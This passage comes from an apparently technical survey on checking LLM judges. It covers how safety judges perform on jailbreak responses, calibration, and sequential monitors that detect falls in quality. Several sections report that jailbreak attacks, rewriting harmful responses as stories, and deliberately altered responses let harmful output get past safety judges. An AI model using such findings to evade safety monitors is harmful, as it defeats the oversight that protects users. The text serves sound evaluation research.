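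After the updates, Saeed and colleagues used 160 new labels to set a confidence threshold for each new kind of data. They checked the results in one run per model. On financial tweets, the models answered only 1% and 7% of cases, with error rates of 40% and 27%. On the original data, the smaller model's error rate was 11.6%, above the 10% target. An update can therefore improve a model's labels without making its confidence reliable enough to decide which cases need a person.

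## Experiments that re-check judges against reference labels on new outputs

An evaluator who never retrains the judge still needs to know how accurate it is on outputs unlike those in the seed set. Several groups have tested this by changing what a fixed judge grades and comparing its verdicts with reference labels, which the researchers treat as correct. These labels came from people, answer keys or a stronger language model, depending on the study.

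Most studies with human labels examine safety judges, which decide whether a response is harmful. Safety researchers usually count a harmful response as a "positive", so a false negative is a harmful response that the judge calls safe. If safe responses are instead counted as the positives, or "passes", that false-negative rate equals one minus specificity, and the false-positive rate equals one minus sensitivity.

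### Safety judges and hostile prompts

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested four existing judges against 6,642 human labels: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. The researchers took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and collected responses from four open-weight models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters and Qwen-3-32B. They made the requests directly and through four attacks, which are ways of prompting a model so that it doesn't refuse. The tests varied the attack, the responding model and the kind of harm, such as cybercrime or disinformation.

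The researchers labelled 2,370 responses themselves. People working through the company Labelbox labelled the other 4,272 after passing a ten-item quiz. The five-point scale ran from outright refusal to full compliance, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. The score reflected the model's attempt to comply, regardless of whether its instructions would work. The researchers reviewed 90 of the Labelbox assignments and agreed with the harmful or harmless label in 95% of cases.

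The main comparison used 2,746 responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of model and attack, so guessing would be right half the time. The judges did little better, with an average accuracy reported as 57% in the paper's text and 53% in a caption. With equal classes, J is twice the accuracy minus one, so 57% accuracy gives a J of only 0.14. The Rogan-Gladen correction divides by J, so with such a weak judge it would multiply the variance of the estimate by about 50 (1/J²).

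A judge with a badly placed threshold can still rank responses well, so the researchers also measured the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't depend on the threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher harm score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, so no threshold would have made it accurate.

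Judges were slightly less accurate on average on the smaller models' responses, but the pattern depended on the attack. Responses to direct requests were among the hardest to judge when they came from Llama-3.1-8B, and considerably easier when they came from the large Gemma model. The HarmBench judge was 45% accurate on the Llama responses and 58% accurate on the Gemma ones. An evaluator therefore can't estimate the loss of accuracy by adding one figure for the model to another for the attack. The individual gaps are less certain than the overall result because each of the 20 combinations of model and attack had about 137 balanced responses on average, which makes each accuracy uncertain by about eight points either way.

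The judges would probably do better on an ordinary stream of responses. People labelled only responses that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful, because most attempts ended in plain refusals that would have used up the labelling budget. This removed many of the easy cases. People found only 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful, or 22% (the paper's text gives 78%, which contradicts its own counts). Nobody labelled the responses that StrongREJECT did not flag, so the study can't show how many harmful responses it missed. Some of the errors may also be differences of definition, since a judge built to look for instructions that work would disagree with people who were rating willingness to comply.

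Using several judges did not solve the problem. On some requests, the four judges agreed almost unanimously and were wrong. Three of them were 51% to 59% accurate overall, but only 17% to 30% accurate on responses that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, their accuracy would not drop this much.

The judge's errors also changed which attack looked most effective. Evaluators usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any of its responses, so an attack that generates thousands of responses has thousands of chances to cause a false alarm. In one comparison, an attack of this kind had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had found harmful. As with the reversed sign on MMLU-Pro, the judge's errors differed enough between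 the attacks to change their ranking.

Keeping only the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70%. This makes comparisons on those requests more reliable but leaves the evaluator with no measurement of the other 59.

### Changing only the style

Responses from different models differ in content as well as style, so *A Coin Flip for Safety* cannot show which of the two misleads a judge. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) changed only the style. A language model rewrote 100 responses that people had already labelled, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as a news report and as a story. People then labelled the rewrites without seeing the original labels, and the two sets of labels matched for at least 99% of responses in every style. Almost any change in a judge's accuracy was therefore due to the judge rather than to a change in the correct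 labels.

Stories had the largest effect:

| Judge | Harmful responses missed, original | Missed as stories | Accuracy, original | Accuracy as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 36% | 83% | 75% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 70% | 70% | 63% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 93% | 91% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 92% | 90% |

The HarmBench judge's increase of 24 percentage points means it missed 12 more responses out of 50. The sample is small, but the same 50 responses appear in both versions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, bullet points slightly improved every judge's accuracy.

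Overall accuracy understated the judges' decline. WildGuard missed six times as many harmful responses as before, but its accuracy fell by only two points because it also raised fewer false alarms. The HarmBench judge's specificity fell from 88% to 64% and its sensitivity rose from 78% to 86%, and both changes make a system look safer. Suppose an evaluator measured that judge's error rates on the original responses, and the system under test then began answering in stories, with 80% of its responses still safe. The judge would accept 76% of the responses, and a Rogan-Gladen correction using the old error rates would estimate the safe share at 97%.

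Eiras and colleagues also showed that deliberately altered responses can make a judge accept every harmful one.

The judges in both studies are fairly old, but newer ones also have uneven error rates. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven safety judges on 37,660 responses that four recent models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi-K2.5, gave to Chinese-language queries. On adversarial queries, no judge had both the highest detection rate and the lowest false-alarm rate. Several language models supplied the reference labels, and three safety experts checked samples of them without seeing the models' labels. The unchecked labels may still contain mistakes that the labelling models shared with the judges.

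The share of unsafe responses in that study ranged from about 1% to 3% on plain queries and from 12% to 30% on adversarial ones. A judge's flags are less likely to be right when unsafe responses are rarer. If a judge catches 80% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 5% of safe ones, four fifths of its flags are right when 20% of responses are unsafe, but about a quarter are right when 2% are unsafe.

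Fine-tuning a judge does not ensure that it stays accurate as models change. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (2025) reports that most judges fine-tuned on current models' responses had difficulty grading those of newer models, though they handled older models' responses relatively well. This matters because a judge in regular use mostly grades newer models. All the judges also lost some accuracy on questions that were not in their training data.

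### Turning a judge's scores into probabilities

Many judges give a score rather than a verdict, and an evaluator may want to read a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the answer is right. The score is calibrated if about 80% of the answers that receive it are right. Recalibration uses a few labelled outputs to fit a formula that converts the judge's scores into better-calibrated probabilities.

Two common recalibration formulas adjust the log-odds of the score, log(s/(1 − s)). Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number T. With T = 2, a score of 0.95 becomes 0.81 and a score of 0.5 stays the same, so the scores become less confident but remain on the same side of 0.5. Platt scaling multiplies the log-odds by one number and adds another, so it can also shift every score up or down. Neither formula changes the order of the scores as long as the multiplier is positive. AUROC depends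 only on that order, so recalibration could not have helped JailJudge separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities are by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A probability of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and a judge that always gave a probability of 0.5 would score 0.25.

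### Reusing a recalibration on another task

In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) tested whether a formula fitted on one task still works on another. They used thirteen judges and eight tasks, including school mathematics, programming and summarisation, and had a small language model answer 40 questions per task. They fitted the formulas on 24 answers from one task and tested them on 24 answers from another, using the new task's remaining 16 answers as a small labelled sample. Including a repeat with a second answering model, they tested 1,176 transfers from one task to another.

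Afrin and Shihab tested whether a simple warning sign, the accuracy gap, predicts how well recalibration will transfer. The accuracy gap is the difference between the share of right answers on the old task and the share on the new one. For Platt scaling, its correlation with the change in Brier score was 0.25, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.55. With the second answering model, the correlation was 0.09. A larger gap may make a bad transfer slightly more likely, but the evidence does not establish this. The correlation would have looked stronger, at 0.44, if they had used the same labels to measure both the gap and the result.

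The gap is uninformative because it compares only averages. Suppose a judge scores half of the answers at 0.75 and half at 0.25, and on the old task those scores match how often the answers are right. On the new task, answers scored at 0.75 are right 25% of the time, and answers scored at 0.25 are right 75% of the time. On each task, half of all answers are right, so the gap is zero even though every score on the new task is off by 50 percentage points.

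The 16 new labels were more useful for fitting the formula directly. These are the results for the eight main judges and the first answering model:

| Formula | Labelled answers used | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 24 from the old task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature scaling | 24 from the old task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature scaling | 168 from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
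| Platt scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature scaling | 16 from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |

Temperature scaling with new labels also worked best with the second answering model, making only 5% of transfers worse. Afrin and Shihab built a formal test that uses the accuracy gap to reject bad formulas. Even with 1,024 labels from the new task, the test detected only 13% of the bad formulas.

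The judges' raw Brier score averaged 0.414, much worse than always predicting 50%. The best method lowered it to about 0.243. Much of the gain may therefore have come from making overconfident scores less extreme. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the only frontier model in the study, started at 0.232. Platt scaling fitted on another task worsened its score by 0.052 on average, while Platt scaling fitted on 16 new labels improved it by the same amount.

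No person labelled any of the answers. For most tasks, a program compared the answer with a key or ran the code against tests, which is reasonable for questions with one right answer. For summaries and for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the program measured how many words the answer shared with a reference text, and a small language model decided the borderline cases, which included 65% of the summaries. Without these two tasks the correlation was similar, at 0.29, so their poor labels do not explain the main result. But the study measures factual correctness, and people's judgements of quality may behave differently. Moving from mathematics to summarisation is also a much bigger change than most chatbots undergo in a month.

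Better probabilities did not always lead to better decisions. In one test, the system accepted answers that scored at least 0.5 and incurred a fixed penalty for declining the rest. Platt scaling fitted to labels from other tasks pushed many scores below 0.5, so the share of accepted answers fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Evaluators who recalibrate scores should therefore also reset any threshold that depends on them. Fitting one recalibration formula that works across tasks or scoring rubrics remains an open problem, according to *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026).

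### Checking whether a calibration can be reused

Causal Judge Evaluation, or CJE, is a method for reusing a calibration that includes a check on each new system. Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, describe four main steps:

1. Score one system's responses with a cheap judge and get reference scores for a small share of them.
2. Fit a curve that predicts the reference score from the judge's score and, optionally, the length of the response.
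3. Score other systems' responses with the judge, convert the scores with the curve and average them.
4. Get reference scores for about 50 to 200 responses from each new system, and test whether the average error of the converted scores is zero.

If a system fails the test, the evaluator refits the curve with labels from that system or declines to report an absolute score for it.

Landesberg and Narayan tested CJE on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts with five systems. Three used Llama 3.3 70B: a baseline, the same setup with a different random seed, and a version with a modified prompt. The fourth used the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and the fifth gave deliberately unhelpful answers. GPT-4.1-nano was the judge, and GPT-5, rather than people, provided the reference scores. The main results therefore show how well a cheap model can stand in for an expensive one. Both models come from OpenAI and may share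 preferences that human readers don't have.

CJE put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order when it had reference scores for 5% of one system's responses, about 250 labels. Averaged over all the sample sizes and label shares tested, it ordered 94% of pairs correctly, compared with 91% for the judge's raw scores. CJE improved the confidence intervals much more. Intervals around the raw scores never contained the true value in 50 repeated runs, while CJE's contained it about 95% of the time.

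CJE cost $4.05, about 14 times less than the $55.00 it would have cost to score every response with GPT-5. The $4.05 is enough only if all five systems can share one calibration, and it doesn't include the labels needed to check this. At the same prices, checking the other four systems with 50 to 200 labels each would add $0.44 to $1.76, making CJE 9 to 12 times cheaper.

Three of the four new systems passed the check. The unhelpful system failed because the converted scores overrated it by 0.31 on a 0-to-1 scale. In a separate test on programming problems, where unit tests supplied the true labels, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own answers by 6.5 points on average. A system's own model is therefore a risky choice of judge, even after calibration.

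Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small sample can miss a real change and errors in different groups of responses can cancel out. For the shop's judge, which errs on 14% of answers, 50 labels would measure the average error to within about 10 points, and 200 labels to within about 5. With 50 labels, an average error of 10 points would go unnoticed about half the time.

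CJE also depends on the balance of the seed set. In another experiment, Landesberg and Narayan compared it with the Rogan-Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses, using each method to estimate how often the first response won. When the seed set matched the test set, CJE's typical error was 0.9 points, compared with 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen. They then changed the first response's win rate in the seed set to 30% or 70%, while keeping it at about 51% in the test set. CJE's estimates were off by 14 points, while Rogan-Gladen's average bias stayed below 0.7, as the theory predicts for prevalence shift. The unhelpful system shows a different risk, which is that a judge can respond differently to a new kind of answer.

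### What a validation report should contain

These experiments show that a single agreement figure is a poor guide to how a judge will perform on other outputs. A validation report should state which outputs the figure describes and give enough detail for someone to repeat the measurement later. Two entries for the shop might look like this, with the second from the month when the document search broke and the new mistakes were harder to spot.

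| | Month one | Month two |
|---|---|---|
| Source of answers | Original chatbot, random sample | Same chatbot after search fault, random sample |
| Human labels | 160 good, 40 bad | 120 good, 80 bad |
| Agreement | 86% | 74% |
| Sensitivity (95% interval) | 90% (84% to 94%) | 90% (83% to 94%) |
| Specificity (95% interval) | 70% (55% to 82%) | 50% (39% to 61%) |

Judge accuracy varied with the responding model, the attack and the style of the response, so evaluators should report results separately for each important group. Measuring a specificity of 70% to within ten points requires labels for about 81 bad answers per group, or about 400 random answers if a fifth are bad. If that is too expensive, evaluators can test fewer groups and list the ones they did not test.

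**Sensitivity and specificity.** Agreement in the shop's table falls by 12 points, partly because bad answers became more common and partly because the judge missed more of them. Only reporting sensitivity and specificity separately distinguishes the two causes. Raw agreement can also be high just because one label dominates. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) translated responses about subjects such as finance into five languages and compared each judge's verdicts across the versions. One judge, Command-A, gave matching safety verdicts 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.09. The study used no reference labels, so it measured consistency rather than correctness.

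The report should give an interval for each rate and for any change between two rates. The shop's two specificity intervals overlap, but the 95% interval for the fall in specificity is about 2 to 38 percentage points, which excludes zero. An interval for a corrected pass rate should include the uncertainty from both the seed set and the judged outputs, as Lee and colleagues recommend.

Evaluators should report whether people, a program or another model supplied the reference labels. They should also report how they chose the outputs, because accuracy on responses that another judge has already flagged doesn't measure accuracy on all outputs. Finally, they should give the share of outputs on which labellers could not settle on an answer. Yang, Huang and colleagues give such outputs a separate "disputed" label.

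The report should record when people labelled the seed set, which version of the system produced the outputs, and the judge's exact version, settings and prompt. It should also record the version of the labelling criteria, because a judge's labels may not reflect a changed definition. Afrin and Shihab did not record the exact revisions of their main judges in the first run, and had to score the answers again to confirm that the results could be reproduced.

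**Unreadable verdicts.** Yang, Hou and Yang consider a judge's reliability to include whether software can read its verdicts and how the software handles the ones it can't read. Afrin and Shihab found that one judge failed to give a readable score for 21% of answers, and the software recorded each failure as 0.5. When they reworded the prompt without changing its meaning, that judge's failure rate rose to 59%. An evaluator who saw only the average score could mistake such a rise for a change in answer quality.

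## Experiments on detecting a fall in quality with few human labels

A validation report describes one month, but quality can fall at any time, so an evaluator has to keep checking. Suppose people at the shop label 50 new answers each week and run an ordinary significance test to check whether the share of bad answers has risen above its usual 20%. If nothing has changed, each test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the chance of at least one false alarm over 52 weeks is 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%.

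Testing all the labels collected so far, instead of only the newest 50, slows the growth of false alarms but does not stop it. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated a stream with a constant mean and computed a conventional lower bound that should exceed the true mean only 10% of the time. The bound met that target when they checked it once, but when they recomputed it as data arrived, the share of runs with at least one error soon passed 10%. That share would approach 100% if the checks never ended.

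An evaluator could instead split the 5% among the tests, for instance in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The total stays at 5%, but the test in week 52 raises an alarm only if its p-value is below about 0.00001. This wastes information, because tests on overlapping data tend to make the same mistakes.

### Betting against "nothing has changed"

Anytime-valid tests avoid the problem by measuring evidence as the winnings from a series of bets. Suppose the shop tolerates up to 25% bad answers. A bettor starts with £1 and bets on each answer before people label it. The bettor's wealth is then multiplied by

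1 + s(z − 0.25)

where z is 1 for a bad answer and 0 for a good one, and s is the size of the stake. With s = 0.8, a bad answer multiplies the wealth by 1.6 and a good one by 0.8. Four bets might go like this:

| Answer | Human label | Multiplier | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | 0.8 | £0.80 |
| 2 | Bad | 1.6 | £1.28 |
| 3 | Bad | 1.6 | £2.05 |
| 4 | Good | 0.8 | £1.64 |

If exactly 25% of answers are bad, the average multiplier is 0.25 × 1.6 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 1, so the bets are fair. If fewer are bad, the bettor loses money on average. Statisticians call the bettor's running wealth an e-process if, under the null hypothesis, its expected value when the bettor stops is at most 1, whatever the stopping rule.

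By Ville's inequality (1939), if the null hypothesis is true, the probability that this wealth ever reaches c times its starting value is at most 1/c. For example, a bettor might start with £1 and stop on reaching £20. If the bettor reached £20 more than 5% of the time, they would have more than £1 on average, which fair bets do not allow. An evaluator who accepts a 5% risk of ever raising a false alarm can therefore raise the alarm when the wealth reaches £20, as in Choi's test of a proposed correction.

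The inequality limits false alarms but does not guarantee that a real fall in quality will be detected quickly. If the share of bad answers rose to 40%, the bettor with s = 0.8 would need about 55 labels to reach £20. If it rose to only 30%, the same stake would usually lose money. The best stake for that smaller change is about 0.27, and even then the bettor would need about 470 labels. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) likewise finds that the expected delay grows as the rise in average loss gets smaller. The bettor does not know the new rate in advance, but can adjust the stake as labels arrive, as long as each stake depends only on earlier labels.

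### Monitoring with human labels only

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply anytime-valid bounds to a model's risk, which is its average loss. If a bad answer has a loss of 1 and a good answer a loss of 0, the chatbot's risk is its share of bad answers. They argue that a monitor should ignore changes in the data that leave the risk about the same, so the evaluator sets a tolerance in advance. The monitor works as follows:

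1. Use the seed labels to compute an upper bound on the original risk.
2. As people label new outputs, compute a lower bound on the average risk since monitoring began. This bound must hold at every check simultaneously.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most the sum of the two bounds' error probabilities. This holds for any kind of change in the stream, as long as the loss has a fixed minimum and maximum and the labelled outputs are representative. MAPIE, an open-source Python library, includes this monitor.

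The size of the seed set limits what the monitor can detect. The shop found 40 bad answers among its 200 seed answers, which puts the upper bound on the true rate of bad answers at about 26%, with 97.5% confidence. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm line is 31%. A rise from 20% to 30% would probably never trigger the alarm, however many new answers people labelled. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations, 1,000 initial labels reduced the allowance for uncertainty to about 2.5 points. An evaluator can also avoid this allowance by setting a fixed limit, such as 25% bad answers.

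They also tested the monitor on a network they had trained on clean images of handwritten digits. They distorted the images in several ways and set a tolerance of ten points. Moving the digit within the image was the only distortion that consistently raised an alarm, although it looks like the mildest one to a person. How different the inputs look is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will fail on them.

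### The cost of a running average

The monitor tests the average risk since the beginning, so a long good record can hide a sudden fall. Suppose a system has had a 10% error rate for 20 periods and then jumps to 30%. With a tolerance of five points, the alarm line is 15%. After k more periods, the average is

(20 × 10% + k × 30%) / (20 + k)

The average reaches 15% at k = 6.7, so it first exceeds that threshold in the seventh period, at 15.2%. Even an evaluator who knew every true label would face this seven-period delay. If quality had been good for 100 periods before the fall, the delay would be 34 periods.

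Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use the same kind of bet as in the £1 example to test whether the risk stays below the limit at every moment. While the error rate is 10%, a careful bettor stakes almost nothing and keeps nearly all of the £1. After the jump, the best stake against a 15% limit would bring the bettor's money to £20 in about 42 labels, although a real bettor would need extra time to notice the change and raise the stake. This monitor can raise a valid alarm about a brief fall in quality that has already ended, whereas a running average responds only to a lasting one.

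Another remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm when any one of the tests signals a change. Podkopaev and Ramdas point out that this gives a weaker guarantee. If each test has a 5% false-alarm probability, the average time to a false alarm is guaranteed only to be at least 20 steps, which may be far too short for a monitor that runs every day. The evaluator would need to set a much lower probability for each test.

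### Monitoring without new labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, replace the true losses with predictions from a second model, which they train on labelled data to estimate the main model's error on a given input. They use more labelled data to choose a cut-off, so that most outputs with predicted errors above it have high true errors. Once the system is in use, the monitor tracks the share of outputs with predicted errors above the cut-off and raises an alarm when a lower bound on that share is too high.

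For the monitor to work, the predictor only has to separate large errors from small ones, not estimate each one accurately. Amoukou and colleagues tested this on four datasets, including house prices and demand for shared bicycles. They removed most of the training examples from one part of each dataset, so that the main model would do badly there, and gradually put them back into the stream. The predictors explained less than 30% of the variation in errors, but they flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error cases. Usually fewer than a quarter of their flags were wrong, though in some tests up to 40% were.

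The false-alarm guarantee assumes that the share of low-error outputs that the predictor puts above the cut-off does not, on average, rise above its level in the labelled data. The evaluator cannot check this without labels. Amoukou and colleagues report only small violations in realistic tests. But if the shop's new chatbot wrote good answers in an unfamiliar style, the predictor might flag many of them and cause a false alarm. Like any label-free detector, the monitor would also miss the shorter refund period.

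### Combining judge labels with a few fresh human labels

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, avoid that assumption by requiring a few new human labels in every period. They use PPI++ to estimate each period's share of bad answers from that period's human and judge labels, so the estimate stays unbiased when the stream changes. Changing the judge doesn't bias it either, as long as the same version scores both the human-labelled and the unlabelled answers in a period. The evaluator chooses λ, the weight on the judge's labels, using only earlier periods, because choosing it from the current labels could bias the estimate.

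The monitor averages the estimates from all periods so far and subtracts a margin w to get a lower bound L. It adds a separate margin to the original estimate to get an upper bound U. The alarm rule is the same as before:

raise an alarm when L > U + tolerance

The margin w has to hold at every check. In a simplified version that Zhang and colleagues use to analyse delays, it is

w = [ ln(1/δ) + ψ(s)V ] / (s × t), where ψ(s) = −ln(1 − s) − s

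Here δ is the allowed probability that the lower bound is ever wrong, t is the number of periods, and s is a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the stake. V is the sum of the squared differences between each period's estimate and the average of the earlier ones. A good judge makes the estimates less noisy, which lowers V, narrows the margin and triggers the alarm earlier. In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues use a version that averages over many values of s.

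However, the combined estimate can be anywhere from −λ to 1 + λ, while human losses are between 0 and 1. The method must rescale the wider range to 0 to 1 before computing the margin, which makes any fall in quality look smaller. Applying the paper's approximate formula to the shop gives the following numbers of human labels before an alarm. The calculation assumes a fixed limit of 25% bad answers, a δ of 5%, one human label for every 50 answers, the best value of s, and the λ that minimises variance.

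| True share of bad answers | Human labels only | With the shop's judge |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 582 | 487 |
| 40% | 89 | 94 |

Using the judge saves about 95 labels when the fall is small but slightly delays the alarm when the fall is large. A large fall is visible after a few labels, so reducing noise matters less than keeping the range narrow.

### The language-model experiment

Zhang and colleagues tested the monitor on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small language model that answered questions from five benchmarks on subjects such as medicine and common sense. At each step, the monitor received one question with its true answer and 15 without. The monitor used a second model's answers to the same questions as the judge labels. From step 200, the researchers added harder questions, chosen because a larger Qwen model got them wrong.

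The true running risk crossed the alarm line at step 280. The monitor with human labels raised its alarm at about step 530, and the prediction-powered monitor at about step 500. Each step used one true label, so the judge saved about 30 labels out of 530, but it had to label about 7,500 more questions.

A better second model brought the alarm forward, as did adjusting λ instead of fixing it at 1:

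| Model supplying the judge labels | Average alarm step, λ fixed at 1 | Average alarm step, λ adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 528 | 509 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 519 | 498 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 492 | 477 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 486 | 472 |
| GPT-4.1 | 461 | 450 |

Even with GPT-4.1, the alarm came 170 steps after the risk exceeded the threshold, compared with about 250 for human labels alone. The default settings allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%, which is lenient for a system where an alarm might stop the service. A stricter limit would lengthen the delays. In a separate test without a harmful change, the false-alarm rate stayed below its 15% target.

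The "human" labels in this experiment came from benchmark answer keys, so the result does not show how well the monitor would work when people disagree about a chatbot's answers. The way the researchers chose the harder questions may also have disadvantaged the Qwen judges, since related models can make the same mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues compared all three approaches in an image experiment. As they added noise to the images, the true running risk crossed the threshold at step 600. The prediction-powered monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, and the monitor that used only true labels raised one at about step 800. A label-free monitor, which relied on assumptions similar to those of Amoukou and colleagues, raised no alarm before the experiment ended.

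When people label outputs only in some periods, Zhang and colleagues use a label-free bound for the other periods. In an image test, this still raised alarms earlier than human labels alone, but it again relies on the unverifiable assumption for the periods without labels.

### What happens when a monitor trusts imputed labels

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025), in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*, tested skipping the correction and using the judge's labels directly in the bets. They monitored the error rate of a model that predicts forest type from map and satellite data, with a tolerance such as five points, and revealed only about 0.5% of the true labels. They trained a second model on these labels to predict when the forest model was wrong. To simulate a growing problem, they corrupted more and more of the labels over time.

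The monitor that used the second model's predictions without correction raised an alarm, with apparently strong evidence, before the error rate had passed the limit. Its bets were on predicted losses, so they were no longer fair, and Ville's inequality, which applies to bets on the true losses, did not cover them. The corrected monitor raised a valid alarm far sooner than one that used only the revealed labels. No monitor raised an alarm in a second stream without corruption, so a test on a stable stream alone would have missed the flaw in using uncorrected predictions.

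Csillag and colleagues correct the bets by selecting outputs for human labelling at random. Suppose the shop labels 2% of answers and uses a stake of 0.01 against the 25% limit. The wealth then changes as follows:

| Judge's label | Human label | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | None | 1.0075 |
| Good | None | 0.9975 |
| Good | Bad | 1.4975 |
| Bad | Good | 0.5075 |

If the human label agrees with the judge's, the multiplier doesn't change. If they disagree, the correction is large, because each labelled answer also represents 49 unlabelled ones. For a bad answer that the judge passes, the average multiplier is 0.98 × 0.9975 + 0.02 × 1.4975 = 1.0075, the same as if people labelled every answer. The bets are therefore fair again, even if the judge is often wrong.

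The stakes must be small when labels are rare. With the earlier stake of 0.8 and 2% labelling, a single good answer that the judge had marked as failing would make the wealth negative, and Ville's inequality would no longer apply. At that stake, people would have to label at least half of the answers. At 2% labelling, the largest stake the method allows is about 0.02.

### Separating harmless changes from harmful ones

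A tolerance sets how much damage a monitor ignores, but an alarm does not show what caused the damage. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) runs two betting monitors side by side to narrow down the cause. Each measures how strange a new case is compared with earlier ones. If nothing has changed, the new case is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking from least to most strange, so nobody can expect to profit by betting on its position.

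The first monitor looks only at the inputs and needs no labels. The second also looks at how well the model predicted the true label. Once the first has found a change in the inputs, the second gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. A mild change in the mix then produces no winnings, because the reweighted old cases already account for it. The two results together suggest a diagnosis:

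| Input monitor | Reweighted monitor | Suggested cause |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | No alarm | Harmless change in the mix |
| Alarm | Alarm | Inputs too unfamiliar for reweighting to help |
| No alarm | Alarm | The right labels have changed |

In the shop example, more refund questions would ideally give the first result, a stream of questions about a product new to the shop might give the second, and the shorter refund period should give the third.

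Prinster and colleagues tested this on medical spending data with a mild change in the mix of people. The model's prediction intervals still contained the true value at least as often as intended, so the change did no harm. An ordinary monitor of this type still raised an alarm, but the reweighted one did not. On image data, the reweighted monitor raised no alarm when images were slightly or moderately brightened, but it did when severe brightening affected 70% of the images.

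They also measured how many cases each monitor needed to detect a change in the correct labels. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method tracked how often the prediction intervals missed the true value. The versions with restarts can start over after a long quiet period, but their limit on false alarms is weaker.

| Dataset | WATCH | Podkopaev and Ramdas | WATCH with restarts | Podkopaev and Ramdas with restarts |
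|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle sharing | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detected the change three to five times faster without restarts, but restarts removed most of the difference. This suggests that much of the slower method's delay came from its record before the change rather than from what it measured. Both methods used a true label for every case, so at the shop's rate of 200 labels a month, even a delay of about 100 labels would last two weeks.

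Prinster and colleagues later corrected the theory behind WATCH. Earlier versions of the paper left out a necessary condition, that a new case may depend on which cases came before it but not on their order. The researchers say the condition holds in the setting they tested, so the experiments are still valid.

The diagnosis is also less certain when two things change at once. If the shop replaced its chatbot in the same month that it shortened the refund period, both monitors could raise an alarm, but according to the table, the only cause would be unfamiliar answers. Labelling a few new answers that closely resemble old ones would help reveal the effect of the shorter refund period, because people would now fail answers of a kind they used to pass.

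## Experiments on telling a changed judge from a changed system

A monitor that checks its estimates against new human labels keeps working when the judge changes. A team without such labels may treat a strong language-model judge as the truth and investigate when its average score falls. The fall could come from a worse product, a new version of the judge or an edited scoring prompt. In the shop example, the broken search and the stricter judge both gave a reported rate of 60%.

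Li tests a way to tell these causes apart. The evaluator keeps a fixed set of outputs with fixed human labels, called anchors, and has the current judge score them again at regular intervals. Changes in the product can't affect the anchors, so if the judge's scores on them move, the judge has changed. If the shop had used its original 200 seed answers as anchors, the judge would still have passed 75% of them after the search broke, but only 60% after the supplier made the judge stricter.

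### How the anchor method works

Li runs two monitors side by side. In the main monitor, a cheap judge scores every item in the stream and a strong judge scores a random sample. The monitor combines them as Csillag and colleagues do, but with the strong judge in place of people. The anchor monitor has five steps:

1. Set aside some outputs with human labels before monitoring starts, and use them for nothing else.
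2. Have the strong judge score all of them, and record the average gap between its scores and the human labels.
3. At fixed intervals in the stream, pick one anchor at random and have the current strong judge score it again.
4. Convert the new gap to a number between 0 and 1, g = (judge's score − human label + 1) / 2, so that 0.5 means the judge and the human label agree.
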